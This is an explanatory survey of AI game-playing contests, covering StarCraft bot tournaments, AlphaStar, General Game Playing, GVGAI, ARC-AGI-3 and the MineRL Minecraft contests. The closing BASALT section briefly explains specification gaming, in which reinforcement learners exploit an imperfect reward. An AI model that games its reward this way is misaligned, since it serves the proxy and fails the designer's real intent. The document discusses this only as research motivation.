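Facebook's AI researchers entered AIIDE in 2017 with CherryPi, which won 69% of its games and came sixth of 28. CherryPi contained hardly any machine learning, so the result was not a defeat for that approach. The team had built it from separate modules so that it could later replace some with trained ones. The submitted version chose from a fixed list of strategies with UCB-1, as UAlbertaBot had done five years before, and used a battle simulation to decide whether to fight or flee. A 13-person team from China came fourth with cpac, the bot with the neural network for unit production. The organisers had installed graphics processors that year for any bot that needed them, but no bot did.

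CherryPi did better in SSCAIT a few months later, winning the division open to everyone. It lost 3–0 to KillerBot early in the knockout stage, then beat it 4–2 in the final. Čertický and colleagues attribute that win to CherryPi's experience from the two bots' earlier games.

SAIDA, a bot from Samsung, won AIIDE in 2018, and Facebook came second. MIT Technology Review reported that Samsung's researchers had coded SAIDA by hand to choose its strategy based on what the opponent was doing. Facebook and the third-placed team, from China, used more modern machine learning. Samsung was working on a version that used reinforcement learning, but it wasn't ready in time.

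SAIDA grew out of an internal programming contest at the company. TeamSAIDA says eight developers started work in January 2018 from UAlbertaBot's code, which they completely restructured. The bot sent out scouts, tracked what they saw, and used that information to change strategy and time its attacks. Most bots at the time picked a strategy at the start of a game and stuck to it, which human players found easy to exploit. SAIDA's ability to adapt during a game was probably a large part of its advantage, although nobody seems to have tested this by running the bot without that ability.

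The teams also had very different amounts of time. The Chinese team built its bot in six weeks by adapting existing code, while SAIDA's eight members spent most of a year writing rules. SAIDA's victory shows that this much work on rules could beat the learning entries submitted in 2018, but not that rules suit StarCraft better than learning. A hand-coded winner was not a failure by the organisers' standards, since AIIDE's call for the 2026 edition lists scripting, along with planning and opponent modelling, among the techniques the contest is meant to exhibit.

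### Stardust and BananaBrain

Protoss bots have dominated since then. Locutus won the 2019 tournament, taking 90.2% of its games and finishing just ahead of PurpleWave (AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, 2019). In a survey for the competition, PurpleWave's author reported using A* to find safe routes around the map and past games to anticipate what an opponent would do, but no reinforcement learning before the contest.

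Stardust won in 2021 with a 95.6% win rate, taking at least 126 of 150 games against each opponent. BananaBrain won in 2022 and 2023. Its 2023 win was close, at 84.5% to Stardust's 83.4%, and again depended on the length of the contest. The Starcraft AI Blog (2023), by Steamhammer's author, notes that BananaBrain took the lead for good around round 145 of 290. Stardust did some learning, but its win rate had been drifting down since round 50.

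Stardust's results also varied widely by map. Against PurpleWave, it lost every game on the map Destination but won 79% on another. The Starcraft AI Blog calls Stardust "strong but not resilient" and suggests that Destination's narrow bridges made the bot's main attack easy to stop.

Steamhammer's records show how far learning between games had come since UAlbertaBot's three openings. In its last 200 games against BananaBrain in 2022, Steamhammer tried 65 openings and won 12% of the time. It tried most of them only once, and lost. Its author had suggested openings that might work, based on games played elsewhere, and one of these won 26% of its 47 games. Against UAlbertaBot, the author turned exploration off and made Steamhammer play the best opening found so far every time. It won 96% of those games. The Starcraft AI Blog explains that any experimenting would have lowered that figure, and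 UAlbertaBot would also have done better in 2012 by sticking to its best opening.

The contest was still running in October 2025, with 11 entrants, according to Steamhammer's *tournament history*. The best hand-built bots are still hard to beat. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave language models one hour each to write a Protoss bot and let them play practice games against existing bots. The bots by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but won only 7% of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. An hour is very little compared with the years people have put into those three. The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the strongest opponents. Steamhammer's author also prepares by playing practice games against the strongest opponents.

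### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, the most famous StarCraft program, never took part in these tournaments. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it for the sequel, StarCraft II. The AIIDE contest had stayed with the original game largely because Blizzard, the publisher of both, did not want people connecting bots to StarCraft II the way the contest connected them to the original.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded games by strong human players. DeepMind considered this step necessary because a program that started from scratch would hardly ever find a workable strategy, much as in NetHack. Versions of AlphaStar then played one another and improved by reinforcement learning. Some, called exploiters, trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main versions so that the main versions would learn to fix them.

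Fortune (2019) reported that AlphaStar had ten wins and one loss against professional players when DeepMind presented it that January. Churchill had estimated in 2017 that a bot would need about five years to beat a human, and AlphaStar beat a professional 16 months later. By August 2019, a revised version ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's European ladder. The Brood War bots were far below this level in their own game. "We aren't even close," Churchill told MIT Technology Review in 2018, referring to the top professionals.

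This is strong evidence that learning can work in StarCraft, but DeepMind and the AIIDE entrants had very different resources. DeepMind trained each of the final version's main agents for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips. Many AIIDE entrants were individuals working in their spare time. The contest's time limits applied only during games, so entrants were free to train their bots for months beforehand. Access to human data differed less, since large collections of recorded Brood War games existed and cpac had learned from one.

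The programs also faced different kinds of opponents. AlphaStar mostly played people it had never met, for a game or a short match, so it needed a style that was hard to exploit. An AIIDE bot played a known group of opponents, often more than a hundred times each, and could benefit from studying them. DeepMind also had to consider fairness to humans, which doesn't matter for bots that only play other bots. The first AlphaStar could view the whole visible map at once, click with perfect precision, and save up its permitted actions for bursts that no person could match. The one defeat came in a rematch, after DeepMind had retrained it with a more human-like view.

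So the successes of AlphaStar and SAIDA leave open whether learning would have won at AIIDE on an ordinary entrant's budget, and whether hand-written rules could have matched AlphaStar with DeepMind's budget. A fair comparison would need both methods to play the same game, with the same interface and similar resources. Samsung might have come close to this in 2018 if its reinforcement-learning version had been ready to play alongside SAIDA.

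## Do contests on unseen games reward more general methods?

Neither SAIDA's StarCraft rules nor AutoAscend's NetHack rules would be useful in the other game. Some organisers have tried to prevent this kind of specialisation by keeping the games secret until entrants have submitted their programs. CIG once hid its StarCraft maps, and MineRL changed Minecraft's textures, but entrants to those contests still knew the rules of the game. According to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, the founders of GVGAI wanted to make it impossible to engineer a program for a single game, because they believed nothing else would stop entrants from doing so.

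### Rules that arrive with the match

The General Game Playing competition began at Stanford University in 2005 and ran every year until 2016. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes it as a response to decades of game research that had produced world-class but highly specialised programs. Entrants had to write a program that could play a wide variety of games given only their rules.

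The rules came in the Game Description Language, a form of logic. For noughts and crosses, a description would list the squares, the moves allowed on each turn (marking an empty square) and the conditions for a win, but no advice on strategy. The organisers also scrambled the names in the rules, so a program couldn't recognise a word like "king" and use stored knowledge of chess.

A program can use such rules as a forward model, to work out which moves are legal, what each one does and whether the game is over. The rules don't include a way to judge who is ahead in an unfinished game. Chess programmers traditionally supplied one themselves, for instance by counting a queen as nine pawns, but nobody could do so for an unknown game.

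The first two winners tried to work out how to evaluate positions from the game's rules. Cluneplayer, in 2005, looked for quantities such as piece counts that seemed to predict the result. Fluxplayer, in 2006, estimated how close a position came to meeting the formal definition of a win. Both then used minimax, a search that assumes each player always picks their best move.

CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 without any such estimate. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers had developed for the board game Go the year before.

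### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The method judges a position by playing many quick games from it, mostly with random moves. These quick games are called playouts. If random play from a position usually ends in a win, the position is probably good. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has examined so far and repeats these steps:

1. Start from the current position. Wherever the tree already contains every possible move, follow the one with the highest UCB-1 score, the formula that UAlbertaBot used to choose openings. On the opponent's turns, use the opponent's win rate instead.
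2. On reaching a position with an untried move, add that move to the tree.
3. Play random moves from there until the game ends.
4. Add the result to the record of every move on the path.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

Suppose a program has three possible moves. The table shows each move's score after ten, eleven and twelve playouts.

| Move | Record so far | Score | After one more playout | After two more |
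|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 wins in 5 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| B | 2 wins in 3 | 1.91 | 1.59 | 1.40 |
| C | 0 wins in 2 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.58 |

The program first follows B, which has the highest score. The tree contains two of the opponent's three replies to B, and both led to wins for the program. It adds the third reply, plays randomly to the end, and loses. B is still just ahead of A, so the program follows it again. This time it picks the third reply for the opponent, because that reply has the best record for the opponent. It loses again, B falls to last place, and the next playout starts with A. The program has found what may be a good answer to the move it had scored highest, without being told how to judge a position.

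Every winner of the General Game Playing competition from 2007 to 2015 used Monte Carlo tree search. CadiaPlayer won three times, and its developers added a refinement that favours moves that have done well anywhere in the search. The 2016 winner, WoodStock, treated the rules as constraints to solve, but it also used a formula like UCB-1 to choose which moves to sample.

### Arcade games

GVGAI replaced board games with simple arcade games, many of them partly random. Entries in its planning tracks never see the rules, but they can query the forward model and have 40 milliseconds to choose each move. An entry that takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds loses its move, and a slower one is disqualified. In each edition, entries play five levels of each of ten hidden games, and earn from 25 points for first place in a game down to 1 for tenth. An entry that does fairly well at every game can therefore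 beat one that excels at two and does badly at the rest.

Monte Carlo tree search was strong from the start. In 2014 a plain version that the organisers had supplied as an example finished third of 18. Adrien Couëtoux's OLETS won with a closely related method that doesn't use random playouts. OLETS stores sequences of actions in its tree instead of the exact positions they led to, and simulates each sequence afresh, which suits games where the same action can have different results. It scores an action by combining its average result with the best result that could follow.

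| Year | General Game Playing | GVGAI, one-player planning |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Cluneplayer (minimax) | |
| 2006 | Fluxplayer (minimax) | |
| 2007–08 | CadiaPlayer (Monte Carlo tree search) | |
| 2009–10 | Ary (Monte Carlo tree search) | |
| 2011 | TurboTurtle (Monte Carlo tree search) | |
| 2012 | CadiaPlayer | |
| 2013 | TurboTurtle | |
| 2014 | Sancho (Monte Carlo tree search) | OLETS (a variant of it) |
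| 2015 | Galvanise (Monte Carlo tree search) | YOLOBOT and Return42 (choose between methods); YBCriber (search for novelty) |
| 2016 | WoodStock (constraint solving) | YOLOBOT; MaastCTS2 (Monte Carlo tree search) |
| 2017 | | YOLOBOT |
| 2018 | | YOLOBOT |

The two-player track went twice to ToVo2 and once to Number27, which both combined several techniques, and to OLETS in 2018.

YOLOBOT won four of the eight one-player editions by first checking whether a game was random. If the game seemed predictable, it searched systematically for a complete solution, over several moves if necessary. Otherwise it switched to Monte Carlo tree search. Return42 made the same distinction but used A* in predictable games and random walks in the others. YBCriber discarded any simulated position that contained nothing new, such as an object in a place it had not been before. This method beat Monte Carlo tree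 search in many games, though puzzles needed a less strict version that also kept positions in which only the combination of elements was new.

More computing time would not have made one method enough. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe a study by Nelson that gave Monte Carlo tree search up to 30 times the normal computing time. The method improved only slightly, mostly by losing less often rather than winning more. Many published refinements helped in some games and hurt in others. MaastCTS2's developer combined several of them and raised the average win rate over 60 games by 17 percentage points, but such broad gains were unusual.

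ColorShapeLinks, a smaller contest held in 2020, used a game like Connect Four in which a line of matching shapes or matching colours wins. One track used the standard board, and the other used a board whose dimensions the organisers revealed only after the deadline. Monte Carlo tree search won on the standard board, but a carefully optimised minimax program won on the unknown one. The contest had few entries and only one hidden variant, so this is weak evidence about the two methods. But it shows that an older method with an evaluation written by hand can still win after the rules change, if the change is small enough for the evaluation to still make sense.

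### The track without a simulator

GVGAI's learning track took away the forward model. In 2017 each program had five minutes to practise on the first three levels of a game, and then played the last two levels ten times each. Four programs entered, and the winner used a simple form of Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation.

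Five minutes is very little, so the organisers relaxed the rules for 2018. They announced the three games in advance, released two levels of each, and let entrants train for as long as they liked. Only two programs entered, both from the same group in Frankfurt. The better one used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. On four of the nine test levels it scored lower than a program making random moves, and on two it scored higher.

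The organisers also trained some neural networks for comparison. In the first game, a network called DQN scored 61.5 on level 3, which was very similar to a practice level, while OLETS scored 41.7 with a forward model. DQN did much worse on levels 4 and 5, apparently because it had learned a particular layout more than how to play the game. It scored −1 on level 4 and 0.3 on level 5, compared with 48.6 and 3.1 for OLETS.

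These scores are weak evidence about the limits of learning, because very few programs competed and each had only two levels to learn from. OLETS also had an advantage over DQN, since it could simulate moves and DQN could not. But DQN would have ranked above OLETS in a contest that scored it only on levels like its practice levels.

### ARC-AGI-3

The most prominent current contest on hidden games also has no forward model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes original puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells them the rules or even the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for the contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics.

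Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. A program's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical person who completed that level. The Foundation divides the person's number of actions by the program's and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions, a program that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

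This formula penalizes every action in the game but not computation. GVGAI's planning tracks had nearly the opposite rule, limiting computation to 40 milliseconds but letting programs simulate as many moves as they could in that time.

The Foundation had seen why this mattered during a 2025 trial contest. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the trial ranked programs by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. StochasticGoose, by the company Tufa Labs, won with a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen. This let it skip useless actions and try a great many others, which might solve a level by chance. The approach performed far worse once the organisers began scoring efficiency.

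### What the ARC Prize rewards

The 2026 contest offered $850,000, of which $700,000 was for the first program to score 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, programs could not use the internet during evaluation, and prizewinners had to publish their code. These rules strongly affected which methods could win, because entrants could not call the strongest commercial models and had to run smaller ones locally.

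The top three entries at the end of June all used small language models with freely downloadable weights. Another program by Tufa Labs, The Duck, came first. It wrote and ran Python code to examine the game and work out what to do. ARC Prize reports that tools the team had built by hand made the program worse. The second and third entries showed a model pictures of the board and asked it for the next action. The third also had an elaborate system for comparing possible actions, but its best run had that system switched off entirely. So the contest favoured good general-purpose models with fairly little added by hand, which is almost the reverse of the result of the NetHack Challenge five years earlier.

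Tufa Labs went on to win the contest with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the grand prize, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results announced on 4 December. Commercial models, which the Foundation tests separately on the semi-private games, have improved even faster. The best score at the launch in March was 0.5%.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory features |
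|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the rest from Faisal. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain from these two features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Models seemed unable to learn new games, apparently in large part because they could not remember their earlier reasoning about them.

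GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, partly by writing the game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and planning with them. Astra had to build its forward model by experiment, whereas OLETS received one from the organisers.

### How far do the methods carry over?

General Game Playing and GVGAI produced methods that worked across many games. Researchers carried CadiaPlayer's refinement over to GVGAI, where combinations that included it raised the overall win rate. But the methods still depended on a simulator. OLETS would not have worked in the NetHack Challenge, or even in GVGAI's own learning track, without major changes. Entrants also still used what they knew about the family of games, if not about each game. YOLOBOT's check for randomness was useful because some GVGAI games were random and others deterministic, and a different search method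 suited each kind. These contests can fairly be said to have rewarded search methods that are general, provided that a fast and accurate simulator is available.

The ARC Prize Foundation worries about the same kind of specialisation. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build supporting software for language models around three of the public games, then tried it on the others. With Duke University's software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Scores on public games are therefore poor evidence of generality. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public set from 30% to 100% with its own agent system, but the Foundation had already released a program that scores 100% on that set by replaying human moves.

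Even when a contest hides its games, a developer could generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. The Foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbering of the puzzles' colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it that numbering. This is good evidence that the model's training included such puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

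The low scores at launch may also have exaggerated how bad the models were at discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the official test in March, completed every level of five public ARC-AGI-3 games when they were translated into text. People were no longer more efficient on these versions. The comparison is loose, because the public games are easier and lost some of their spatial logic in translation. Still, it suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the difficulty. The Foundation had concluded from the Duke result that perception was not the limiting factor, but the model in that test had code to help it inspect the grid.

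Better evidence of generality comes from outside the contest. Fox and colleagues won the ARC Prize's paper award with the searchable log they also used in NetHack. GPT-6 Astra, which had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, also did very well at writing programs for Huang and Xiao's unpublished dungeon game. These tasks are very different, so skill at one family of puzzles can't fully explain the results. The contest probably had little to do with Astra's abilities, though, since OpenAI built Astra as a general-purpose model.

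Astra's progress in NetHack has been much more limited. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person a few minutes, and the designers avoided anything that requires outside knowledge. NetHack takes much longer and requires a lot of it.

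## What happened when a contest banned hand-written behaviour?

GVGAI and ARC-AGI-3 discouraged specialised programs by hiding the games. Entrants to the MineRL Diamond contests of 2019 to 2021 knew the game was Minecraft, but the rules banned hand-written behaviour. In 2021 the organisers added a second track with the same task and no such ban. These contests are therefore the nearest thing to an experiment on rules, although the two tracks differed in several ways at once.

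### From a log to a diamond

An entry started at a random place in a newly generated world, carrying nothing, and had 15 minutes of game time to obtain a diamond. It received an image of 64 by 64 pixels and a list of its possessions, and chose an action 20 times a second. Each item depends on earlier ones. Wood makes a pickaxe that can dig stone, stone makes a better pickaxe that can dig iron ore, and a furnace turns the ore into iron for the pickaxe that can dig diamonds. The first of each item in a run earned a reward:

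| Reward | For the first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Log |
| 2 | Planks |
| 4 each | Stick, crafting table |
| 8 | Wooden pickaxe |
| 16 | Stone |
| 32 each | Furnace, stone pickaxe |
| 64 | Iron ore |
| 128 | Iron ingot |
| 256 | Iron pickaxe |
| 1,024 | Diamond |

A run that collected everything scored 1,571, and one that lacked only the diamond scored 547. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) explains that the rewards rose steeply to favour entries that came close to a diamond over those that reliably collected easy items.

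People usually make an iron pickaxe within ten minutes. A program acting at random has practically no chance of finding a diamond, according to the original proposal, *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021). The organisers therefore gave entrants over 60 million frames, or roughly 830 hours, of recorded human play.

### The restrictions

The organisers wanted methods that learned from little experience and would work outside Minecraft. They used a different check for each restriction:

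| Restriction | How the organisers enforced it |
|---|---|
| At most 8 million steps of practice in the game | They ran each finalist's training code themselves, from scratch |
| Limited computing | They stopped training after six days in 2019 and four days in later years |
| No networks already trained on Minecraft | They deleted large files from submissions (over 4 MB in 2019, over 30 MB in 2021) and cut off the internet |
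| No reliance on how Minecraft looks | They changed the textures for the final round |
| No use of the names of actions and items | From 2020 they scrambled both, and changed the scrambling for the final round |
| No hand-written behaviour or rewards | They read the code |

Eight million steps come to about 111 hours of play, or 444 runs of full length. Skipped frames counted towards the limit.

Reading the code required detailed rules about what counted as hand-written. Under the rules in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021), an entry could give itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, but not for approaching things that looked like trees. Entries could use a trained network to switch between skills, but not a line of code that switched because a certain item was in the inventory. Teams also could not define a combined action, such as walking forward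 for two seconds.

The organisers scrambled the actions with two neural networks, one that turned every action into a list of 64 numbers and one that turned such a list back into an action. An entry had to output 64 numbers with no information about which combination meant "jump". The organisers left the images unscrambled, but they scrambled the inventory and the human recordings in the same way as the actions, so a program could still learn by imitation.

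### How teams got round a huge choice of actions

The organisers introduced scrambling because of what happened in 2019. The rules that year let teams specify actions by hand as long as the choice did not depend on the state of the game. Milani and colleagues report that all of the top nine teams cut down the set of actions, for instance by removing ones that expert players almost never used. Entrants put a lot of effort into this, and the new textures did not prevent it.

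In 2020 many teams applied k-means clustering to the scrambled actions in the human recordings. This method sorts points into a chosen number of groups and represents each group by its centre. One team used 120 possible actions and another used 150, and each trained a network to choose among them. The team with 150 found that some rare but essential actions disappeared when there were too few groups.

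Scrambling stopped teams from picking actions by name. Teams still narrowed the choices, but with an algorithm that would also work on recordings of other games, which is arguably what the organisers had hoped for. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* that scrambling "completely prevented" teams from shaping actions, which is true only of picking them by name.

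Scores fell sharply between 2019 and 2020, from 42.41 points to 13.29 for second place and from 40.80 to 12.79 for third. Some of that drop probably happened because teams had relied on knowing what the actions meant. But the organisers also allowed two fewer days of training, the entrants were different, and the pandemic had begun.

### Two tracks, one task

In the open track of 2021, which the organisers called "intro", teams could write any code they liked, train for as long as they liked on any hardware, and see the real names of actions and items. AIcrowd's *challenge rules* still barred them from extracting extra information from the game. Three teams appear in the final rankings of both tracks:

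| Team | Open track | Restricted track |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 (first) | 22.97 (second) |
| X3 | 442.38 (second) | 76.97 (first) |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 (third) | 8.84 (fifth) |

WinOrGoHome's open entry obtained 21 diamonds in 100 runs, whereas no program had obtained any in the first two years of the contest. Diamonds accounted for 215 of its 645.55 points, so it must also have reached the later iron stages in most runs.

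This entry learned its behaviour entirely by reinforcement learning, but the team used human knowledge to shape the problem it had to learn. They designed 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and added rewards that reflected which items depended on which. The entry then trained on 2.5 billion frames, or about four years of play.

In the open track, by contrast, X3, a team from the Chinese company Tencent, hard-coded everything except chopping down trees, using a behaviour tree like AutoAscend's in NetHack. Hand-written colour filters recognised certain blocks, and one combined action kept attacking until the inventory changed. The entry made an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and found a diamond in 10%.

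Kanervisto and colleagues explain that chopping was the exception because finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to write as rules, so learning works better. Making a pickaxe takes only a single if-then statement once the program has the materials. The two entries suggest that when a contest allows any method, the best mixture of hand-written rules and learning may still contain a lot of learning, unlike in the NetHack Challenge of the same year. But this evidence comes from only two teams, and WinOrGoHome's training run was enormous.

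### The restricted winner

X3's restricted entry was called JueWu-MC. Its developers, Lin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *JueWu-MC*, had an algorithm divide the human recordings into seven stages, based on when rewards arrived. One network looked at the scrambled inventory and decided which stage the program was in. Each stage then had its own method:

| Stage | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
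| Chop wood | Imitation combined with reinforcement learning | 92% |
| Wooden pickaxe | Vote among ten networks that copied the most common human sequence | 96% |
| Stone | Training on the human recordings alone | 96% |
| Furnace | Random choice among three groups of actions | 87% |
| Iron ore | Reinforcement learning, with extra reward for situations typical of successful attempts | 46% |
| Iron pickaxe | Random choice among three groups of actions | 11% |
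| Diamond | Same as for iron ore | 0% |

Each rate applies only to runs that reached that stage, so about one run in 27 ended with an iron pickaxe. The random choices, though they look odd in a contest about learning, worked because the clustering had already reduced the options in those stages to three, so the program would soon pick the right one.

The chopping stage also shows how hard it was to decide which kinds of reward shaping broke the rules. Lin and colleagues shaped the reward there so that it rose as the program approached a rewarding situation. The rules banned shaping by hard-coded functions of the game's state. A reward like this need not be defined in terms of trees or anything else in Minecraft, and the organisers let the entry stand after reviewing the finalists' code. But it has much the same purpose as the bonus for approaching trees that the rules gave as an example of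 cheating.

The runners-up used pure imitation. WinOrGoHome improved an entry from the previous year based on clustering. The third-placed team, SneakySquids, trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to predict a player's next action from the last ten seconds of play. The rules allowed this because GPT-2 was public and had not been trained on recordings of Minecraft. The model learned faster and scored higher than a similar network without the language training.

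### What accounts for the gap?

The best score in the open track was more than eight times the best in the restricted track. The quality of the entrants can't explain much of this gap, because the same teams did far better in the open track. The tracks also differed in the amount of training, the readable names, and the freedom to write behaviour by hand, and the effects of these differences are harder to separate.

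WinOrGoHome's score rose 28-fold without the restrictions, but its open entry also trained on over 300 times as many frames as the restricted track allowed. X3 is a better guide to the effect of the ban because its open entry was mostly code, so long training probably contributed much less. It still scored nearly six times as much as JueWu-MC. The cap on training steps may not have been JueWu-MC's main problem, since its developers used only four million steps in their reported experiments. Most of X3's lead therefore probably came from hand-written behaviour and the readable inputs that made it possible.

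Smaller differences also affected the scores. JueWu-MC scored over 100 in its developers' tests but 76.97 in the contest, a drop they blame on an update to the contest software. It also faced altered graphics in the final round.

Even in the restricted track, the organisers had hand-written part of the behaviour for everyone. The contest software let a program craft an item with one command, whereas a person has to open a menu and drag materials into place. Restricted entries still often failed to make the wooden pickaxe, which a program needs only once per run and so rarely practises making.

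### The price of enforcement

Limits on training time and steps were easy to enforce, but enforcing the ban on domain knowledge required judgement. In 2019 entrants asked many questions about the ban through several channels and never got a single comprehensive answer. Milani and colleagues add that a committee spent more hours than planned looking for hand-written rules in the code. The final results were also late because the organisers had to let every training run take its full time on the specified computers.

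These checks did not catch everything in time. The team cit-ec.de originally won in 2020 with 72.51 points, nearly half of the finalists' combined score. The organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules, which made HelloWorld the winner with 39.55 points. Kanervisto and colleagues mention the disqualification in a footnote but don't say which rule was broken. Guss and colleagues still list cit-ec.de as the winner in their account of the 2020 contest, where they present the results as evidence that the design worked.

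The restrictions probably also discouraged people from entering. The number of individual participants fell from 1,115 in 2019 to 707 in 2020 and 468 in 2021. The organisers opened the second track partly because they thought the contest had become too hard for newcomers, and submissions then rose from 490 to 1,190. They recommend that other contests offer an easier track too, as long as it does not replace the harder one.

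In return, the ban made scores a better measure of learning. JueWu-MC nearly doubled the best legitimate score of 2020 under the same main restrictions, and its developers could not have done that by hard-coding the crafting steps. Guss and colleagues had suggested retraining entries on a second game to test whether their methods were general, but the 2021 contest still used only Minecraft. They also acknowledge that entrants' knowledge of the game influenced their designs, such as the decision to divide the task into stages.

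### What later Minecraft programs used

The next breakthrough needed far more data and computing power than the contest allowed. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) recorded the keys and mouse movements of paid Minecraft players. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer which keys a player pressed from the video frames before and after each press. That network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the players in it. After further training by reinforcement learning, VPT became the first program to craft diamond tools.

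VPT used a mouse and keyboard like a person, with no crafting commands. With these controls, learning by trial and error alone is almost hopeless, because collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A program that randomly attacked half the time would do that about once in 2^60 attempts.

Brandon Houghton, a co-author of VPT, had helped organise the contests, and VPT used imitation followed by reinforcement learning, much like the entry that came third in 2019. AlphaStar had also used that sequence, however, so the idea may not have come from the contest. VPT also abandoned the goal of learning from limited resources. Training the imitating network took 720 graphics processors about nine days, over 1,600 times as many processor-days as a finalist had in 2021. In effect, VPT combined training on the scale of the open track with the restricted track's ban on hand-made actions.

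DreamerV3 came closer to what the organisers had wanted. It learns a forward model of a game and trains inside it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch. DreamerV3 also used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, which is much better evidence of generality than any MineRL entry had. But it did not use human recordings, and the contest was meant to encourage their use.

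Its successor, Dreamer 4, does learn from people. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, Dreamer 4 builds its forward model from 2,500 hours of VPT's recordings, imitates the players, and then improves by practising only inside the model. In the diamond tests reported in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a sequence of prompts guides it from one intermediate task to the next, which the restricted track would probably have banned.

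None of this shows that later researchers adopted the techniques that won the restricted track, but the task and software are still in use. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program that uses MineRL's software, and *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) includes mining a diamond from scratch among its tests.

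By 2026, language models could go well beyond the diamond by writing the behaviour themselves. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a Google model the single goal of defeating the dragon at the end of the game. The team had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours, by which time it had written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Faldor and colleagues supplied no strategy or game-specific tools of their own. But the programs used Mineflayer, a public library with hand-written code for finding routes and digging. Mineflayer also reports blocks hidden behind solid rock.

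*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that kind of hidden information helps. It gave language models a set of hand-written tools and an hour of game time, four times the MineRL limit. When the tools could read hidden blocks, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs. The same models did so in 32% to 40% of runs when the tools could use only information about what the program had seen or touched. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 72% without hidden information.

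A ban that covered only the information that reached the model would have left most of this advantage in place. For two of the models, Yi and colleagues restricted the information that the model received or requested, but let the tools keep reading hidden blocks. The tools' access alone restored 70% to 98% of the lost score.

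## What happened when alignment researchers ran game contests?

MineRL Diamond's organisers could state their goal exactly, as a list of items worth points, but many of the things people want from AI systems are harder to define. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make these systems do what people intend. In 2021, alignment researchers led by Rohin Shah at the University of California, Berkeley, started a sister contest called BASALT. It used Minecraft tasks with no programmed reward, such as building a beautiful waterfall, and people judged which entries did best.

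Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) explain in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning leads to specification gaming because it treats the reward as a complete definition of good behaviour, when the reward is only imperfect evidence of what the designer wants. The organisers hoped that learning from human feedback would help, and linked it to the argument that a powerful enough system with the wrong objective could cause an existential catastrophe.

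They were also unhappy with existing tests. Researchers often tried out such methods on Atari games, where the goal is easy to infer from the game. Bad play gets the character killed, so even a program that only looks for new experiences and never sees the score tends to score well. In Minecraft, by contrast, nothing pushes a player towards building a house.

### Four tasks and few rules

| Task | What the entry had to do | Time limit in 2022 |
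|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a natural cave and stop inside it | 3 minutes |
| Waterfall | Make a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Animal pen | Fence in two animals of the same kind beside a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| House | Build a house in the style of the village, then give a tour of it | 12 minutes |

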